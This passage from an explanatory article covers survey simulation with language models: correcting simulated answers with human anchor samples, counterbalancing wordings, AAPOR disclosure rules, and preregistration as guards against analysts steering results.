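| 3 points | 4,356 | 8,712 | $43,560 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | $98,000 |

At half a cent each, 3,136 simulated answers would cost about $16. Weighting makes the human experiment more expensive. If the weights raise the variance by half, each arm needs about 2,350 people to detect a 5-point difference.

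If the city only wants to compare the two sides' questions, it can divide one arm of 1,570 people among ten wordings from supporters and the other among ten from opponents, so that 157 people answer each wording instead of 1,570. Comparing the two averages is then as precise as comparing two single wordings, but the results for individual wordings are very uncertain.

Suppose the consultant's wording raised simulated support by 11 points over a neutral one. If it raises support among real residents by about as much, the wording works on people too. If it has no effect on them, the simulated gain was model error. With 1,570 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points, so finding no difference would not rule out a small effect. The experiment also cannot show which wording is fairer.

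### Correcting a simulation with human answers

If the city can afford a few hundred interviews, it can use them to correct the simulation. These interviews form a human anchor sample, and the standard way to combine them with simulated answers is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds the mean simulated answer to the mean gap between human and simulated answers in the anchor sample:

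corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

Here, f(x) is the simulated answer for a person with characteristics x, and y is a real person's answer, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The first sum covers N people whom the analyst only simulates. The second covers the n people in the anchor sample, whom the analyst both interviews and simulates.

Suppose the city simulates 10,000 residents with the "end single-family zoning" wording and gets 46.9 percent yes. It then asks 400 randomly chosen residents the same question and compares their answers with their simulated probabilities of saying yes. A renter with a simulated probability of 0.64 says yes, which is a gap of +0.36. An older homeowner with a simulated probability of 0.34 says no, which is a gap of −0.34. Of the 400, 51.5 percent say yes, while their simulated probabilities average 47.3 percent, so the mean gap is 4.2 points.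 Adding this to the original 46.9 percent gives a corrected estimate of 51.1 percent.

This correction makes it nearly pointless to search for a favorable model. If a different model added 11 points to every simulated answer, the first term would rise by 11 points and the mean gap would fall by 11, so the corrected estimate would stay the same. The analyst should still fix the configuration before the human answers arrive. With only 400 people, corrected estimates from different configurations can differ by 2 or 3 points by chance, and someone could pick the highest.

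*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because both simulated averages estimate the same population quantity. If the 400 people who agree to an interview differ from other residents in ways that the weights don't adjust for, the corrected estimate will still contain that error. Wei and Zhu (2026) likewise note in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the method does not by itself fix coverage or nonresponse bias.

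### The wording effect that remains

The correction removes the model error, m(w,c) − h(w), but leaves the human wording effect, h(w) − μ. In the zoning example, real support is 55 percent with the apartment wording and 51 percent with the single-family wording, for an average of 53. A perfectly corrected simulation would report 55 or 51 percent, depending on which question the city asked its 400 residents. Someone choosing the wording could still shift the result by 4 points, and the figure would look more trustworthy because it rests on human answers.

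The city can remove this effect by randomly assigning each wording to half of the anchor sample. It simulates all 10,000 residents with both wordings, corrects each result using the 200 people who heard that wording, and averages the two. The expected estimate is then 53 percent, and the city needs no extra interviews. With more wordings, fewer people hear each one, but the average remains about as precise. The result still depends on which wordings the city chooses.

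### How much the simulation adds

The 400 interviews already give the city an estimate of 51.5 percent without any simulation. The simulated answers can only make that estimate more precise, and so far they have not done so by much. If a simulation predicts a share R² of the variation in people's answers, and the simulated sample is very large, the interviews are worth about

n / (1 − R²)

interviews without it. In the zoning simulation, yes probabilities range from 0.34 for older homeowners to 0.64 for renters. If real differences between the groups were the same size, R² would be about 0.06, and 400 interviews would be worth about 426.

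Wei and Zhu measured the gain in precision for 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They used census data on more than 3 million people as the larger sample. The best language models made the surveys as precise as ones with about 3 percent more respondents, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers made them as precise as ones with 7 to 12 percent more. Stronger language models are now available, but they might not do much better with the same personas, which contained only demographic and economic facts. Language models were more useful when there were no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents.

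Weak predictions can make the estimate worse than using the interviews alone. Suppose the simulation gives each person a definite yes or no, and these answers correlate with the real ones at 0.28, the figure Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini. If both sets of answers are about evenly split, the gap between them has a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the human answers. The 400 interviews would then be worth only 278. To avoid this, analysts multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

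corrected estimate = λ × (mean simulated answer) + mean of (y − λf) in the anchor sample

The formula leaves out the model when λ = 0 and is the plain version when λ = 1. Here the best weight is λ = 0.28, which gives the 400 interviews the precision of 434.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both versions on three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers per question. The table gives the range of averages across four ways of simulating respondents with older models.

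| Estimate | Average error, relative to the true value | Change in precision compared with the 100 human answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation alone | 35–86% | – |
| Plain correction | 7–19% | Equivalent to 32–43% fewer people |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 3–5% | Equivalent to 1–7% more people |

Krsteski and colleagues call the error in the middle column "bias", but with 100 people some of it is sampling noise. The plain correction missed by 7 to 19 percent here, although it is right on average over many samples. The tuned weights averaged about 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 human answers. The test is therefore weak evidence that the simulation was worth adding, though it is good evidence that a small human sample can correct a bad simulation.

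Correcting the overall result also does not guarantee accurate results for every group. On the diet question, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A publisher could therefore correct the citywide figure and still lead with a misleading one for renters, so a claim about renters needs a correction based on enough renters.

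An analyst with several questions also has to divide the interviews among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to do this before any human answers exist. A question generally needs more interviews when the gap between human and simulated answers varies more. If the standard deviation of that gap is twice as large for parking as for rents, giving parking twice as many interviews minimizes the combined variance of the two estimates.

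### Averaging and counterbalancing

Some choices, such as the order of answers, need not be left to the publisher. If a model reports 56 percent support when "support" is listed first and 44 percent when "oppose" is listed first, a publisher with an agenda could choose either order and defend it. Counterbalancing removes that choice by using both orders equally often, which gives 50 percent support in this example.

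The same approach works for answer labels and for reversed questions, such as "Do you support the change?" and "Do you oppose the change?" Five unordered options have 120 possible orders, so the analyst would normally pick one at random for each persona. A scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" makes sense only in forward or reverse order. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that randomizes or reverses the order of questions and answer options, changes the answer labels and adds paraphrases.

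Nine wordings, two answer orders and two directions of the question make 36 versions. Spreading 10,000 answers over them gives about 278 per version, so averaging across versions requires no more answers than before. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend averaging over several prompts, repeated runs and models, and reporting how many of each the researchers used. Their protocol is for labelling business texts, a task on which small design choices moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points, but the same approach suits a simulated survey.

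Publishing the spread across the 36 versions is as important as publishing their average. If support is above 50 percent in 34 of them, the majority depends little on which version is used, but if it is above 50 percent in only 19, the publisher should not report a majority. Averaging does not remove errors that all the versions share.

### What AAPOR asks for

Rothschild and colleagues propose four criteria for judging AI in survey research: validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability. Sensitivity is whether small or plausible changes lead to substantively different conclusions. Researchers can test this by rewording prompts, altering the input data or replacing the model. With simulated respondents, they can also vary whether they ask questions separately or together and whether they accept "don't know" as an answer. If the conclusions change a lot, Rothschild and colleagues advise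 caution and suggest that the model may be unsuited to the task.

This criterion is the most likely to expose a fragile result. A steered simulation would easily pass the reliability criterion, which requires consistent results under the same conditions. But the report deliberately sets no universal thresholds, so publishers decide which changes to test. The consultant could try five mild paraphrases of the most favorable wording, find support between 57 and 60 percent, and call the result robust.

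The report also has two levels of disclosure. The required disclosures, which are part of AAPOR's code, apply when AI acts as an interviewer, respondent or analyst. They cover what the AI did, whether and how people checked it, and how many human respondents took part. Publishers must label synthetic data clearly and must not call the process of producing it a poll or survey. These rules would expose simulated answers presented as human ones, but a publisher could meet them without revealing the prompt or the model.

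The enhanced disclosures include the model's name and version, the reasons for choosing it, the dates of use, settings such as temperature, the prompts and, where feasible, the code. Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to require these disclosures for publication. An auditor needs most of these details to run a rank test. However, the report lets a publisher that cannot share the exact prompts give a general description instead, which would not be enough to rerun the simulation. Neither level of disclosure includes how many other versions the publisher tried.

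Pollsters generally do not have to disclose that they used AI to help write the questions, because readers can inspect the finished questionnaire. Readers can spot an obviously loaded question this way, but they cannot detect steering by selection, because the evidence is in the rejected wordings. If a campaign uses a silicon sample to find the wording that suits it best and then polls real people, it might regard the simulation as part of writing the questionnaire and never mention it.

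### Preregistration and full reporting

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Full reporting means publishing the results from every configuration they ran or planned to run. Each of these practices exposes some forms of steering and misses others:

| Practice | Steering it can expose | Steering it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
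| Required disclosures | Simulated answers presented as human ones | Choice of wording, persona or model |
| Enhanced disclosures | A loaded persona prompt or unusual settings | Versions tried and discarded |
| Sensitivity tests | A result that depends on one wording or model | A frame shared by every version tested |
| Preregistration | Changes made after seeing the registered results | A private search before registration |
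| Full reporting | A favorable result picked from the declared configurations | Slanted choice of topics or configurations |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form that covers the gap in AAPOR's lists. Researchers report the exact prompts, model versions, settings and rules for excluding answers, along with the history of their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Readers could then take into account that an honest analyst had tried 15 prompts, though an adversary could lie about the number.

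Preregistration is easy to fake when the language model already exists, because a researcher can run it privately, find a favorable configuration and then register that configuration. In an ordinary study, researchers who register before collecting data can't know the results. To prevent this kind of faking, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the whole procedure and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The registration has to define which models are eligible, or the researcher could wait for a convenient one.

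They tested this on 20 models with two tasks that had known answers. One was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, where there should have been none. The other was to judge which of two days' food had fewer calories, where the answer should have been the later day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations and counted one as "hacked" if it overshot the right answer by at least 3 percentage points. Between 73 and 74 percent of the hacked results did not recur with the next model. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven hacked results did not recur.

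The calorie figure probably overstates how much switching models protects against steering. Each run used 100 comparisons, and a model guessing at random would overshoot by 3 points about 3 times in 10, so some of the hacked results may have been luck that would have disappeared with any new model. Both tasks also involve judging text rather than simulating opinions. Switching models protects best against quirks of a single model. A wording such as "assistance to the poor", which raises support among people, would probably raise it in the next model too.

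Full reporting shows the range of results whether or not anyone searched for a favorable one. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins) recommends choosing the plausible configurations in advance and publishing a specification curve, which plots all their results from lowest to highest. A consultant's 59 percent would then appear at the top of a curve centered on 48. The paper also recommends registering which feature of the human data the simulation should match, since a configuration that matches one feature well may match another badly.

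A few extra configurations cannot adequately replace the whole curve. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, as it does people's. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and presented them as a robustness check.

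When a human survey is already planned, researchers can register simulated answers before it begins. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this for the Baltimore Area Survey. They built 1,271 simulated respondents from people who had taken the 2025 survey, giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026 they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions new to that year's survey, which 1,161 residents then took.

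The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. It was even better at predicting which questions would divide city and county residents, with a correlation of 0.88. On a scale from 0 to 1, 14 of the 22 simulated averages were within 0.10 of the human ones. But the simulation predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, and only 37.5 percent had. It also failed to rank the questions by how much conservatives and liberals differed, though the differences were so small that even two random halves of the human sample agreed poorly on that ranking.

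The team registered its predictions before the human answers existed, so the model cannot have memorized those answers. The team could have tried several configurations before registering, but it could not have chosen one for its fit to the new answers. Registering first therefore protects the claim that a simulation predicts people well. A publisher could still privately choose the configuration that shows the most support for a policy, but the human survey would then show how far off that result was.
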